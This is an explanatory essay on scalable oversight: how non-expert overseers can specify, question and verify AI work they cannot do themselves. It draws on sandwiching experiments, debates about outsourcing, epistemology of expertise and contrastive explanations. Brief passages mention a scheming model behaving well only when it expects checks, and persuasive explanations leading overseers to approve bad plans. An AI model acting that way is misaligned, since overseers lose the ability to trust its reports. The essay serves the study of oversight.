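# How non-experts can direct and evaluate an AI more capable than themselves

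## Directing and judging work one could not do oneself

People have long hired surgeons, builders and lawyers to do work they could not do themselves. They now also give such work to AI systems, which often produce things that the person who asked for them could not have produced and cannot fully follow. Scalable oversight is the study of how to keep human supervision reliable as AI systems become more capable than their supervisors. The overseer is the person who directs a system and decides whether to accept its work, and here the overseer is less capable than the system at the task.

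Suppose a bakery owner who cannot program wants her customers to be able to order cakes online. She describes the shop in a few paragraphs to an AI agent, a system that writes files, runs programs and works through many steps without further instruction. By evening she has a website that takes orders and payments. The website looks right, but it may still be wrong for either of two unrelated reasons.

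She may have asked for the wrong thing. She did not write that a wedding cake needs four days' notice, because everyone in the shop knows it. She asked for an easy way to cancel but never considered who pays for a cake that is already in the oven. The specification gap is the difference between what the overseer wants and what she writes in her instructions. It consists of things she knows but left out and things she has not yet decided. Even a careful reader could not learn the undecided things from her instructions.

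Or the system may have built something with faults that she cannot see. She can place a test order and watch it arrive, but she cannot tell whether two customers could both buy the last cake by ordering at the same moment, or whether a stranger could download everyone's address. The verification gap is the difference between what the system produces and what the overseer can check.

A person can be unable to specify what they want yet able to judge the result, or the reverse. Someone who sits for a portrait may be unable to describe the picture she wants but know at a glance whether she likes it. A mathematician can state a conjecture precisely but be unable to judge a three-hundred-page proof of it. The bakery owner has both problems, and they make each other worse, because she tests the website against her idea of what it should do and doesn't test the parts she has no idea about.

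Much then depends on the level of abstraction at which the owner and the system communicate, meaning which details their descriptions include. The same software can be described in several thousand lines of code, a page of rules about notice periods and refunds, or one sentence. The owner can judge the rules, but she cannot tell from reading them whether the code follows them.

### The first sandwiching experiments

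To test a method of oversight, the experimenter needs to know the right answers, but the overseer must not know them. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, proposed a way to arrange this called sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task at which a model already beats ordinary people but falls short of specialists. Non-specialists then try to get reliable work out of the model using the method being tested, without consulting specialists or anything they have written. Specialists score the result at the end. For example, people without medical training might try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a doctor or opening a textbook.

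Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a first, simplified version of this experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants got help by simply talking with the model, a dialogue assistant that is weak by 2026 standards. One task used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. The other used QuALITY, which has reading questions about stories of some 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit so that nobody could read the whole story. Ten hired participants, five to a task, answered 100 questions with the model's help and then another 100 without it. The researchers excluded one person from each group because those two outscored the model when working alone (84% and 89%). They used existing answer keys in place of specialists.

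| Percentage of answers correct | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| People alone, votes pooled | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, votes pooled | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People who knew less than the model got better answers from it than it gave when asked directly. They also became more confident, and on the exam questions they became overconfident, with average confidence rising from 54% to 80% while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. When the pooled vote of the four participants reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right on only 81% of the exam questions and 88% of the reading questions.

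Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false statements that sounded confident and plausible. On the reading task, participants could check the model's claims by asking it for a quotation and looking for it in the story. On the exam questions, they could do little except question the model again. Some asked it whether each of the four options was true or false, using a fresh conversation each time, and looked for contradictions.

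Two features of the design made the participants' position easier than a real overseer's. First, they saw the correct answer after each question, which was meant to help them learn which strategies worked. This seems to have taught them little, as their accuracy rose by 0.7% between the first half and the second. Second, every question came with four options, one of them right, so there was no specification gap. The experiment therefore measured how well people judge answers to questions that somebody competent had already framed.

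### The ignorant client

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, John Wentworth (2023) thinks most of the trouble comes from how the problem is framed. He writes about alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, but his argument applies to any field that the person directing the work understands poorly. He starts from a comic sketch in which a client orders seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. A cleverer specialist would not help her, because she does not know what she needs, what to ask or which of her requests make sense.

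Wentworth adds that the sketch is too optimistic because it includes a real expert. It takes some expertise to tell an expert from a confident fool, so an ignorant client is at least as likely to hire the fool. The same problem arises with an AI system. A client who writes a prompt cannot tell whether the answer is an expert's or merely sounds like one. If she rates answers for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes a model more likely to produce the sort of answer people have rated highly, she reinforces whatever happens to impress her.

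This is hard to fix because such a client usually does not know that she has failed. In Wentworth's example from the GPT-3 era, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of its plan. A colleague inspects the model's internal workings and finds no attempt to deceive, so the two conclude that they can trust the answer. Neither notices that the model was only producing a likely continuation of the text. Better interfaces would prevent some of these mistakes, but their designers have to know which mistakes to guard against. Wentworth advises the client to learn something about the field, and he expects even partial knowledge to help.

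Commenting on Wentworth's essay, Jonathan Paulson objected that its argument proves far too much, since most office work is mental labour delegated to someone else. No single person could design an iPhone, yet iPhones work. Paulson explained that people can very often be confident that work is right without being able to do it themselves. The alignment researcher Jan Leike bases a research programme on the same principle in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are poor at finding bugs in a large codebase, but if a second model points out a suspected bug, they can much more easily judge whether it is real.

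Computer science has an exact version of the idea that checking work can be easier than doing it. Filling in a very large sudoku may take a computer an impractically long time, but checking a completed grid takes one pass. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes", and most theorists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly. When another commenter brought this up, Wentworth replied that complexity theory starts from a formally specified problem, so nobody has to ask whether the specification matches what the client wants. In his view, that question is the usual reason outsourcing fails.

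Checking work may be easier than doing it and still be too hard for the person who has to check. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, disputes the idea that checking is easy. He writes that if he closely studied any object in his house, he would usually find flaws that he had never noticed and would have paid to avoid. If a contractor sends him a large piece of code, he cannot tell whether it does what he wants or has security holes, and specifying what he wants in a formal verification tool would take at least as much work as writing the code. Even if he is right, checking may still be easier than doing, because someone who buys a mediocre refrigerator would have built a worse one. For many purchases, that is enough. But if a fault in the bakery owner's website would expose her customers' addresses, she needs checking to be feasible for her, not just easier than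 building the site.

A reviewer who finds a piece of code too tangled to judge can reject it and ask for a plainer version. This takes care of much of the work that is merely obscure, but it does not help with a fault in code that looks plain. A fault planted on purpose is even harder to find, because the attacker needs only one hiding place and the reviewer has to search everywhere.

Anyone can judge some results. The commenter DirectedEvolution pointed out that building a rocket took the best engineers in the country, but the whole world could see that the astronauts had reached the Moon and come home. On this view, a layman can commission anything if he can recognise success, he can offer a credible reward for it, and somebody is able to do it. Louis XV had enough money to reward the inventor of a smallpox vaccine, but his age had no accepted way to test a medicine, so the first condition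 failed. Wentworth mostly agreed. The conditions sort the bakery's worries fairly well. The owner can check in a minute whether orders arrive, just as the world could see the Moon landing. No comparable event shows her that the site is secure, and if it isn't, she finds out late.

According to Wentworth, much outsourcing succeeds mainly for reasons other than the ease of checking. Often the person delegating the work could have done it, as when a former programmer who now manages assigns a task to another programmer. Otherwise the product is usually standard, like a simple will or mortgage, and experts can tell to some extent when other experts do it badly, even if clients cannot. He gives the example of medicine, where placebos easily fool patients but other doctors have at least a rough idea of what should work.

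Wentworth contrasts this with the case of his uncle, who runs a septic-tank business and hired someone to write a simple program to track customers. The program is slow and full of bugs. Simon Fischer replied that someone doesn't need to be a programmer to notice that, and Wentworth agreed that his uncle had noticed. But his uncle could not tell in advance whether a developer was competent, could not afford to keep paying for the whole program to be rewritten until he found one who was, and probably does not know how much better it could have been.

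The uncle's case is similar to the bakery owner's, and AI changes only part of it. She can easily get more versions of her website, so she can keep trying in a way that he could not, but she still does not know what a good one would be like. Her software is also about as far from a standard product as software gets, and no professional checks the agent's work unless she arranges it. She can make the software somewhat more standard by telling the agent to use an established payment service that thousands of other shops rely on, instead of payment code that nobody else has ever run.

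Steven Byrnes also objected that if people cannot recognise a good solution from an AI system, they will not recognise one they produce themselves, so the argument gives no reason to prefer doing the work by hand. Wentworth answered that those who want to hand over alignment research are mostly people who have avoided studying the problem. That reply concerns who does the outsourcing, and in making it Wentworth concedes a good deal about outsourcing itself. The same difficulty applies to the bakery owner, whose alternative to the AI is a human developer she can judge no better.

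Vanessa Kosoy, in a later review of the essay, defended the comparative claim by arguing that if understanding an idea were no easier than having it, a person with a correct solution could never convince anyone else, and in practice people do. She was less sure about a system trained to explain its answers as helpfully as possible. People can train it on questions they know the answers to, but they cannot test whether the training carries over to a field where they don't know the answers.

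### What a novice has to go on

Philosophers have discussed a version of the client's predicament since Plato, whose Socrates asks in the *Charmides* whether a layman can tell a real doctor from a pretender. In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice, while remaining a novice, could be justified in believing one of two experts who contradict each other. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments the two experts give, the agreement of further experts, the credentials and ratings other experts have given the two, signs of interest or bias, and the two experts' past records.

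Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice, because many of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot find out whether they are true. The novice can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other does not, and take this as a sign of who knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign, since a well-coached witness can give them too. This warning applies even more to language models, which write fluently whether their answers are right or wrong. In the sandwiching experiment, confident, plausible falsehoods misled the participants.

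On the agreement of other experts Goldman has a short proof, and it bears directly on the common habit of asking an AI system the same thing twice. Let H be the disputed claim, and let X and Y stand for the first and the second expert's belief in it. The weight of their joint testimony is the ratio of its probability if H is true to its probability if H is false, and this ratio splits into two factors:

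P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not-H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not-H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not-H)]

The first factor is how strong the first expert's word is as evidence on its own, and the second is how much the second expert's agreement adds. If the second expert simply follows the first, he agrees as often when the first is wrong as when the first is right, so the second factor equals 1 and his agreement adds nothing.

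If an adviser endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, her endorsement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by four. A novice who was 50% confident in the claim should then be 80% confident. Endorsement from a second, equally reliable adviser who errs independently should raise his confidence to 94%. Followers who simply repeat the first adviser's opinion should leave it at 80%, however many there are. Goldman notes that the second adviser need not be wholly independent for his agreement to add evidence, as long as he would sometimes have caught the first one's mistake.

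Two copies of one model, or two models trained on much the same text, are likely to share many errors. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, pooling the four participants' answers to the exam questions gained almost nine points when they worked alone, but under three when they all used the same model. On the reading task, where each person could check the model against the story, pooling gained one point without the model and nine with it. The sample of four people and a hundred questions is too small to prove much, but the pattern is what one would expect if relying on the same source had cancelled most of the benefit of pooling on the exam questions.

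Goldman thinks past records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice may later be able to check an answer that only experts could assess when it was given. Hardly anyone can say now whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see. Likewise, a motorist who could not judge a proposed repair can tell whether it got the car running. Repeated success is unlikely to be luck, because a stranded motorist or a Moon programme faces an enormous number of possible courses of action. But Goldman admits that a novice can rarely get the record he needs, and he calls his conclusion mixed. In the bakery's case, the record is also limited to outcomes that have come to light. An agent that has built a hundred working websites has shown that it can build working websites, but it has shown much less about their security.

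Economists study sellers who exploit this kind of ignorance. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) is about credence goods, where the seller knows better than the buyer what quality the buyer needs. These are usually contrasted with goods whose quality the buyer learns sooner or later. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) gives the examples of clothes, which buyers can inspect in the shop, and wine, which they can judge after drinking it. A motorist whose car runs again after a repair still does not know whether it needed a new engine or a turn of a screw.

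A buyer who can't judge an expert's work can lose in three ways. He may get less than he needs (undertreatment), get more than he needs (overtreatment), or pay for something he never got (overcharging). The losses appear to be large. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family, and a US Department of Transportation survey in which more than half of car repairs were judged unnecessary.

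The remedies in these trades do not require the buyer to become an expert. A motorist who asks for the old part back knows at least that the mechanic replaced it. Liability and warranties make undertreatment expensive for the seller. When pharmacists rather than doctors sell drugs, the doctor earns nothing from a needless prescription. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, sellers do best by posting prices that leave them no reason to cheat. This holds if customers are alike, if it would be wasteful to have one expert diagnose and another repair, and if either the buyer can verify which treatment he received or the law holds the seller liable for providing too little. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer's (2020) review of later research also discusses reputation and second opinions.

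The bakery owner could borrow from this list by having one system write down what the shop needs and a different one build it, or by paying for a second opinion, though Goldman's proof applies to both approaches if the two systems make the same mistakes. But she is worse off than the motorist, because a car that has not been repaired enough will not start, while an ordering site without proper security takes orders as smoothly as any other. In the economists' model, the buyer can see afterwards whether his problem is gone, and she may not be able to see even that. Liability and reputation also affect only those who stand to lose money or customers, which here can only be the company behind the agent.

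### The price of understanding, and the process behind the work

An overseer who cannot follow a piece of work today could often follow it after enough study. For example, a programmer reviewing an AI agent's change to a large program can read the surrounding code, run the tests and go through the agent's steps one by one, and in a day or two she will know how good the change is. But the agent makes dozens of changes in that time, so she has to decide how long to spend on each, and this determines which faults she will catch. If the agent must wait for her verdict before continuing, her review also delays the work.

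Much of scalable oversight deals with work that can be checked given enough time or expert help. Its methods succeed if they give the same quality of checking for less human time, or better checking for the same time. They may do nothing for work whose faults the overseer could not find however long they studied it. A month's course in programming would not get the bakery owner far, but two days of a security specialist's time would probably tell her most of what she wants to know about the security of her customers' addresses, so for her the verification gap is largely a matter of price. If one check would use up a project's whole budget, however, it makes no difference whether the overseer could have understood the answer.

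Adding more people does not always produce understanding either. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, doubts that a giant team of average crowd workers could evaluate a new piece of string theory, even with the task divided into many small parts. He suggests evaluating the process that produced the work as well as the work itself. In his example, a reader of a string theory textbook by a group of professors can try to judge the book, which is output-focused evaluation, or ask who wrote it and how, which is process-focused. Most real judgements mix the two. Nearly everything on Goldman's list apart from the arguments is evidence about the process, and so is most of what a patient knows about a surgeon.

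Process evidence is harder to get for AI systems than for people. A researcher who reads a colleague's paper usually has good reason to think the colleague was trying to do good research. With a model, she has to establish this from its behaviour on tasks she can judge or from an inspection of its internal workings, and then infer how it will behave on tasks she cannot judge. Carlsmith points out that this inference fails if the model is scheming, meaning that it secretly seeks power, because such a model could behave well wherever it expected to be checked.

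How much evaluators must rely on the process depends on the field, and Carlsmith accordingly divides research into three kinds, all of which are part of alignment research. In the first, people can measure improvement with a single number. The second, ordinary empirical science, requires judgement, but experiments correct it, and people have a good record of telling sound work from unsound. In the third, which he calls conceptual research and which includes philosophy and long-range forecasting, people can only think and argue, and their disagreements last.

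Overseers can already delegate the part of the work that can be measured. Anthropic's paper *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* describes how the company's model Claude, working autonomously, trained other models to do better on public benchmarks for ten categories of alignment failure, and found fixes for all ten without degrading the models' capabilities. An overseer who could not have devised any of those fixes can still see that the scores improved. But she cannot tell from the scores whether the benchmarks capture the failures she cares about, because that depends on how the task was specified.

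## Choosing the level at which to ask and to explain

Suppose the bakery's website has been running for two years and holds 12,000 customer records, with names, addresses, past orders and notes about allergies. The database has become slow, so the owner asks the agent to move everything to a new one. The agent writes code to transfer the records, tests it on a copy and asks for her permission to switch over. She can ask it any question before she decides.

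She might point at one of the instructions, which programmers call a query, and ask, "Is this query correct?" The agent may answer yes, or that the query drops every row with an empty key. Neither answer helps her, because she does not know what either would mean for her shop.

If she asks "Is it good?" instead, she will understand the answer, which will almost certainly be yes. But a careless agent would give the same answer as a careful one, so it won't help her decide. "Good" is also so broad that no single fact would disprove the answer.

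She does better to ask, "Which records could we lose, and how would I see that we lost none?" Suppose the agent answers that the new database allows only one customer per email address, so it would merge two people who share one, and that it cuts notes off after 255 characters. The owner knows that several couples order from a shared address, and that a cut-off allergy note could put someone in hospital. She can delay the move until the agent has fixed both problems. Afterwards she can compare the totals. If the old database has 12,000 customers and the new one 11,960, 40 are missing. She couldn't detect a shortened note from the totals, but she can look up the customer with the most allergies and read the entry.

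That question meets three conditions that an overseer can check before asking any question. She would understand what each possible answer implies for her shop, different answers would lead her to different decisions, and she could expose a false answer by checking the plainer facts underneath it, such as a total or the text of one note. "Is this query correct?" fails the first condition because she would not understand the answers, though a programmer could ask it. "Is it good?" fails the other two, since the answer would not affect her decision and no fact could refute it.

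There has to be a way to find out if an answer is false, because people in the first sandwiching experiments accepted false statements that were clear and relevant. The owner should also open the two databases and look at the totals herself, because if the agent reports both, she is still relying only on the agent.

By asking what could go wrong, she also learns where to look. If the move had damaged 1% of the records and she read 20 chosen at random, she would have only an 18% chance of finding a damaged one (1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18). She would have to read about 300 for a 95% chance. If she knows that the damage would be in shared addresses and long notes, she can find it in a few minutes. But the agent's list of dangers may be incomplete, and a random sample is better protection against the dangers it leaves out.

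The idea that a description should keep only what bears on a choice can also be expressed mathematically. *Summarising and Comparing Agent Dynamics with Contrastive Spatiotemporal Abstraction* (2022) describes a way to compare how AI agents behave by sorting the situations they meet into a few broad groups. A grouping scores higher the better it lets an observer tell the agents apart and lower the more groups it has, so a detail on which the agents do not differ adds nothing to the score.

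### An explanation as the missing detail

*Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) works out precisely how much detail a robot that plans its own actions should include when explaining them to someone who knows less than it does. In the paper's example, a mission controller on Earth supervises a rover on Mars. A sandstorm offers valuable data, but the rover plans to return to base before driving to a good viewpoint, and the controller wonders why it doesn't go straight there. It may be enough to tell her that the rover needs a new battery pack to watch the storm for half an hour. The engineer who designed the planning software might prefer to be told the number of the pack the rover is carrying, because he knows which packs would run out too soon.

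The rover's software plans with a model of the task. The model contains statements that can be true or false, such as "the battery is above 75%", a starting situation, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, the statements that must be true before the rover can perform it, and effects, the statements that it makes true or false. A plan is a list of actions. It works if each action's preconditions are true when the rover is due to perform it and the goal is met at the end.

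An abstraction of this model is the same model with some facts deleted wherever they occur, including in descriptions of situations. In the 2018 paper, an action that lost a precondition also had its effects made uncertain. *Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) removed this complication. Both papers assume that the controller's understanding of the task is one of these abstractions, so she knows less than the rover's software contains but believes nothing false.

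Deleting facts can only remove obstacles. Every plan that works in the full model also works in the abstraction, but some plans work only in the abstraction because the precondition that would have stopped them is gone. Someone with a sparse picture of a task may therefore be too optimistic about a plan but never too pessimistic. If a plan fails in the sparse picture, it also fails in the full one, so a short explanation can prove to an overseer that a plan won't work. It can't prove that a plan will work, because the deleted details may include an obstacle. For example, one sentence about email addresses can show the bakery owner that the move would merge customers, but a similar sentence couldn't show her that the move is safe.

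The possible abstractions form a lattice with the full model at the bottom, and each step up deletes one fact. If four facts can be deleted, the lattice has up to 2^4 = 16 models.

The controller's question contains a foil, the alternative she expected, which here is the direct route. A set of facts E explains a set of foils F if no plan in F reaches the goal in M + E, which is her model M with those facts restored. The best explanation makes the fewest separate changes to her model.

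In the worked example, the rover must collect a rock sample. It plans to drive to the lander, recharge, drive to the rock and take the sample. The controller, who knows nothing about the battery, would have sent it straight to the rock. In the full model, sampling requires a battery above 75%, the battery starts below that, and recharging at the lander raises it. Once she learns this, she can see that her plan would fail at its last step. She does not need to know about the battery levels that other actions require or about the rover's storage space.

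An engineer would already know about the battery requirement. In the 2021 version, he proposes that the rover drive to the rock and charge there from its solar cells. The battery requirement doesn't rule out that plan, but he doesn't know that the solar panels are off.

| Plan | Neither fact known | Battery fact restored | Both facts restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lander, recharge, rock, sample | works | works | works |
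| Rock, sample | works | fails at sampling | fails at sampling |
| Rock, charge from the sun, sample | works | works | fails at charging |

### Guessing what the overseer already knows

The software is not told in advance which facts the controller lacks, but it can infer some of them from her foil. She thinks the direct route would work, so the software can remove from the lattice every model in which that route fails. It then takes the sparsest of the remaining models, of which the rover example has two. An explanation that refutes the foil in these models also refutes it in every fuller one, because additional facts only add obstacles.

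Sreedharan and colleagues proved that this caution does not lengthen explanations with facts the controller already knows, as long as abstraction means only deleting facts. She believes in the foil despite the facts she already knows, so none of them can refute it, and a minimal explanation leaves them out.

The problem is much harder when there are several foils at once. Each fact rules out some of the foils, and the software has to find the fewest facts that together rule out all of them. This is the well-known set cover problem, which Sreedharan and colleagues used to prove that finding the shortest explanation is NP-complete. Nobody knows a fast method that solves every case of an NP-complete problem.

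The natural shortcut, called a greedy method, is to pick the fact that defeats the most foils for its cost and then repeat with the foils that are left. Suppose there are six foils. Fact A defeats foils 1, 2, 3 and 4, fact B defeats 1, 2 and 5, and fact C defeats 3, 4 and 6. The greedy method starts with A and then needs B and C as well, although B and C would have been enough without A. It can't go very far wrong, because a standard result limits its cost to 1 + ln k times the minimum, where k is the largest number of foils that any single fact defeats. (Both papers give the limit as ln k, which is slightly too strict. Here it would allow only 2.8 facts, and the greedy method uses three.)

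An overseer who asks about one alternative plan at a time avoids all this. A restored fact rules out a plan by adding a requirement that the plan does not meet. Each fact does this on its own or not at all, so one fact is always enough to rule out one alternative.

That holds when the overseer's alternative is impossible. Often the alternative would work but be slower or more expensive, and then several facts may matter together. In the 2021 tests on such cases, the average explanation needed between 4 and 6.6 facts, depending on the task.

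When an alternative is merely worse, Krarup, Coles and colleagues look for a detail that would close the gap if it were ignored (*How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, 2026). In one problem, a driver takes meat to a butcher and cereals to a grocer, and the meat spoils after 21 minutes without refrigeration. The drive takes 10 minutes from the depot to the grocer, 15 from the grocer to the butcher, and 20 from the depot to the butcher. A refrigerated truck can visit the grocer first and drive for 25 minutes. An unrefrigerated truck has to visit the butcher first and drive for 35. If meat did not spoil, both could take the shorter route, so spoilage accounts for the whole ten-minute difference. Saying that the unrefrigerated truck takes a longer route is also true, but it only describes the difference. The researchers put eight such questions to 20 people and found that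 they do explain differences by singling out details like this.

### What the experiments showed

The 2018 experiments involved no human users. The researchers took 30 problems from each of five standard planning tasks, treated half of the kinds of fact in each task as possibly unknown to the user, and generated foils from randomly chosen abstractions. For one foil in the rover task, the smallest explanation made an average of 3.6 changes to the user's model, whereas telling the user everything would have made 169. For four foils, the smallest explanation made 10.9 changes, compared with 193 for telling the user everything. The greedy method's explanations for four foils were 5% larger than the smallest, but it found them in 49 seconds instead of 204.

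Sreedharan and colleagues also demonstrated the method on a robot that puts away groceries but leaves a jar of sugar for a human to shelve. A novice who asks why the robot doesn't finish the job is told that it can't reach the shelf while holding the jar. An expert who suggests a particular grip lower on the jar is told that the robot would then hit the table.

In the first test with people, in 2021, 28 students played a puzzle game in which they had to push a box to a target without knowing the rules. When they tried an illegal move, half of them saw the complete rules and the complete state of the game, while the others saw only the parts related to their mistake. Those who saw less finished in 164 seconds on average, compared with 201 for those who saw everything, and rated the game as less mentally demanding. With only 14 people in each group, the difference in time could be due to chance.

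A later paper, *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2025), deals with people who might know every relevant fact and still be unable to reason through them. In one example, a kitchen robot reports that it cannot bake a cake. Its software has considered more movements and possible slips than anyone would want to read about. To give a shorter explanation, the software makes the task easier by assuming that the robot never slips and can reach everything. The cake is still impossible, because there is no whisk. This explanation is a valid proof, since if the easier task is impossible, the real one is too. The owner can check it by opening a drawer.

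The researchers then asked 180 people to read an explanation of why a journey to catch a flight would take more than an hour, and to work out how to shorten the journey. One group got a version of about 1,500 characters, simplified in four ways, and another got the full description of about 4,600. Those who answered correctly took 238 seconds on average with the simplified version and 394 with the full one. Sreedharan and colleagues also cite as evidence for simplification that 22 people answered correctly with the simplified version and 18 with the full one. However, more readers of the full version had failed a check on whether they had read the instructions or had run out of time. Among the rest, 81% were right with the simplified version and 86% with the full one, so the experiment gives good evidence that simplification saves time but little evidence that it prevents mistakes.

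Length alone did not explain the delay. Four more groups each read a version that lacked one kind of simplification. Readers took 300 seconds with a version of about 3,200 characters that kept unneeded facts, but 370 seconds with a shorter version of about 2,300 characters that kept actions irrelevant to the question. Considering and ruling out irrelevant options seems to slow readers more than reading additional text does.

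Although the full description slowed readers down, 90% of them called it satisfying, compared with 85% for the simplified version. The gap is too small to mean much in groups of this size, but satisfaction clearly did not rise with speed. Sreedharan and colleagues suspect that the full description's length impressed people. An overseer should not treat her feeling of having understood an explanation as evidence that she has.

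Foils also have a drawback. A user study in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) compared complete explanations of an AI agent's behaviour with contrastive ones, which describe only how it differs from some known behaviour. The complete explanations generally worked better when they were no longer than the contrastive ones, and no worse when they were longer. Readers of a contrastive explanation have to keep the known behaviour in mind. This is probably easier for someone who proposed the alternative herself, but the extra effort is a reason not to answer every question with a comparison.

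### When the overseer is mistaken

The method assumes that the overseer's understanding has gaps but no errors. Suppose the mission controller knows that sampling needs a battery above 75% but wrongly believes that driving recharges it. She would still propose the direct route. The software would infer from her foil that she didn't know about the battery requirement, and would explain that requirement instead of correcting her belief about driving.

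In 2021, Sreedharan and colleagues showed that the method can work despite such errors if the software allows for the user being wrong about any fact in its model. For each fact it explains, it then has to describe every way that fact enters the task. The controller would then be told which actions need the battery above 75% and which actions raise it, and she would see that driving is not among them. Once that fact is fully corrected, her foil fails whatever else she believes. But the explanation is longer and repeats things she knew, and her other errors remain.

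*A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai, Miyazawa and colleagues, 2021) addresses the case where the user and the robot describe situations in the same terms, but the user wrongly predicts what actions will do. The software first looks for steps that are hard to avoid on the way to the goal. To find them, it simulates some random moves from each situation on the best route, then heads for the goal again and counts how often it has to pass back through that situation. When the user proposes a sequence of actions, the software simulates it and answers with the first hard-to-avoid step that the sequence would miss.

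Both approaches need a shared vocabulary. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues have the user supply the concepts for the explanation, but this does not help a user who lacks the necessary concept.

A false belief can do more harm when it fits the plan. Suppose the bakery owner wrongly thinks that her hosting company makes a backup every night, and the agent plans to delete the old database right after the move. Nothing in that plan surprises her, so she has no foil to offer and never uses the method. She would need a question that does not depend on surprise, such as "What are you relying on to undo this if it goes wrong?" If the agent mentions the backups, she can ring the hosting company to check that they exist.

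The method also assumes that the system's model is accurate and that the system reports it honestly. An explanation shows only why the foil fails according to that model. To find out whether the rover's battery really is low, the controller has to check the battery reading.

### Fitting a language model's answer to its reader

People usually set the level of a language model's explanation by telling it what kind of reader to write for. Models follow such requests only roughly. Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, asked several models from 2025 to answer 98 scientific questions at five levels, from college student to senior researcher. They checked whether each step up in level brought a larger share of unfamiliar words, more separate facts and more characters.

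The answers nearly always got longer from one level to the next, but in other respects they often didn't follow the requested order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with additional reasoning did best on unfamiliar words, with a measure that rose at all four steps for 46% of the questions. All three measures rose together for only 17%. If each step were a coin toss, a measure would rise four times in a row about 6% of the time, so the model was certainly responding to the request, but a reader could not rely on it. The models mostly managed the step from college student to junior doctoral student but had more trouble with the finer distinctions above that. When the levels ran from child to expert instead, the best result for unfamiliar words was 80%.

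Panigrahi and August also gave 16 people a slider for choosing among five such versions. Thirteen liked the flexibility, and ten said the levels needed to be more distinct. With an ordinary chat window, seven typed the level they wanted.

Readers often fail to recognise the intended level of an explanation, too. In *ELI-Why* (2025), people acting as teachers judged the level of explanations that GPT-4, by then an old model, had written for three stages of education. At every stage, some of their judgments did not match the intended level.

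Another approach is to estimate the reader's state of mind. *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that explains plans, such as a schedule for three robots and a worker on a building site. The program distinguishes AI experts, experts in the field of application and non-experts. It cannot observe a reader's attention and understanding directly, so it estimates them from feedback and then chooses the tone, amount of detail and layout that the reader is most likely to accept. Vázquez and colleagues tried its explanations on 32 people, but regard the results only as first insights into how well tailoring explanations to the reader works.

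Aiming for an overseer's acceptance is risky, because an explanation that persuades her to accept a bad plan would count as a success. Readers' ratings have a similar weakness. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split a model's reasoning into steps that a reader can check separately, and people rated this format more useful and easier to use. Those ratings do not measure how many of the model's errors readers would catch.

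An explanation in simple words can also leave out a fact the reader needs. The agent could describe the bakery's database move in words a child would understand and not mention that some customers share an email address. The owner would follow every sentence and approve a move that merges those customers' records.

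## Turning a vague wish into instructions the system can follow

The bakery owner asks the agent to send her regular customers a discount code before Christmas. "Regular" could mean someone who has ordered at least five times, orders every month or has spent more than a certain amount. The agent has to choose one of these definitions before it can search the database. If it chooses five orders, the code goes to a bride who placed six orders for one wedding and never came back, but not to the café that started ordering weekly this month.

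The owner knows whom she means but has trouble finding words that the agent will turn into the right search. In *What It Wants Me To Say*, Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) use the term abstraction matching for this problem of finding the wording and level of detail that a system will reliably turn into the intended action. Language models made the problem less visible. Older voice assistants usually failed outright when they could not interpret a command, so the user knew to try again. A language model nearly always does something, and the user has to work out from the result how it interpreted her words.

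Their remedy is to translate in both directions. The system turns the request into code and runs it, then turns the code back into a plain instruction that should make the system do the same thing again if submitted. The user can edit this instruction and send it back. Because the instruction has to work as a command as well as explain the code, reading it teaches the user how to phrase the next request.

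In the paper's example, a journalist has a spreadsheet of twenty astronauts. One column gives the hours each has spent in space, and another lists their missions, separated by commas. She types "calculate average mission length". The system writes a line of code, which she never sees, and adds a column of results in which some cells are empty. Next to the table, it describes the two steps it took: create a column called "Mission Length", and fill it with the hours divided by the number of times "STS" appears in the list of missions. STS is the label for Space Shuttle flights, so the count was zero for anyone who flew only on other craft, and the division failed. She changes the second step to count the commas and add one, resubmits it and gets the right column.

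The empty cells were a lucky clue, because the same mistake can also produce a number that looks right. Joseph Acaba spent 3,307 hours in space on two missions, one on the Shuttle and one on a Soyuz. The faulty code would have counted only one mission and given him an average of 3,307 hours instead of 1,653.5. The journalist would probably miss that if she scanned the column, but she can see the mistake in the restated step.

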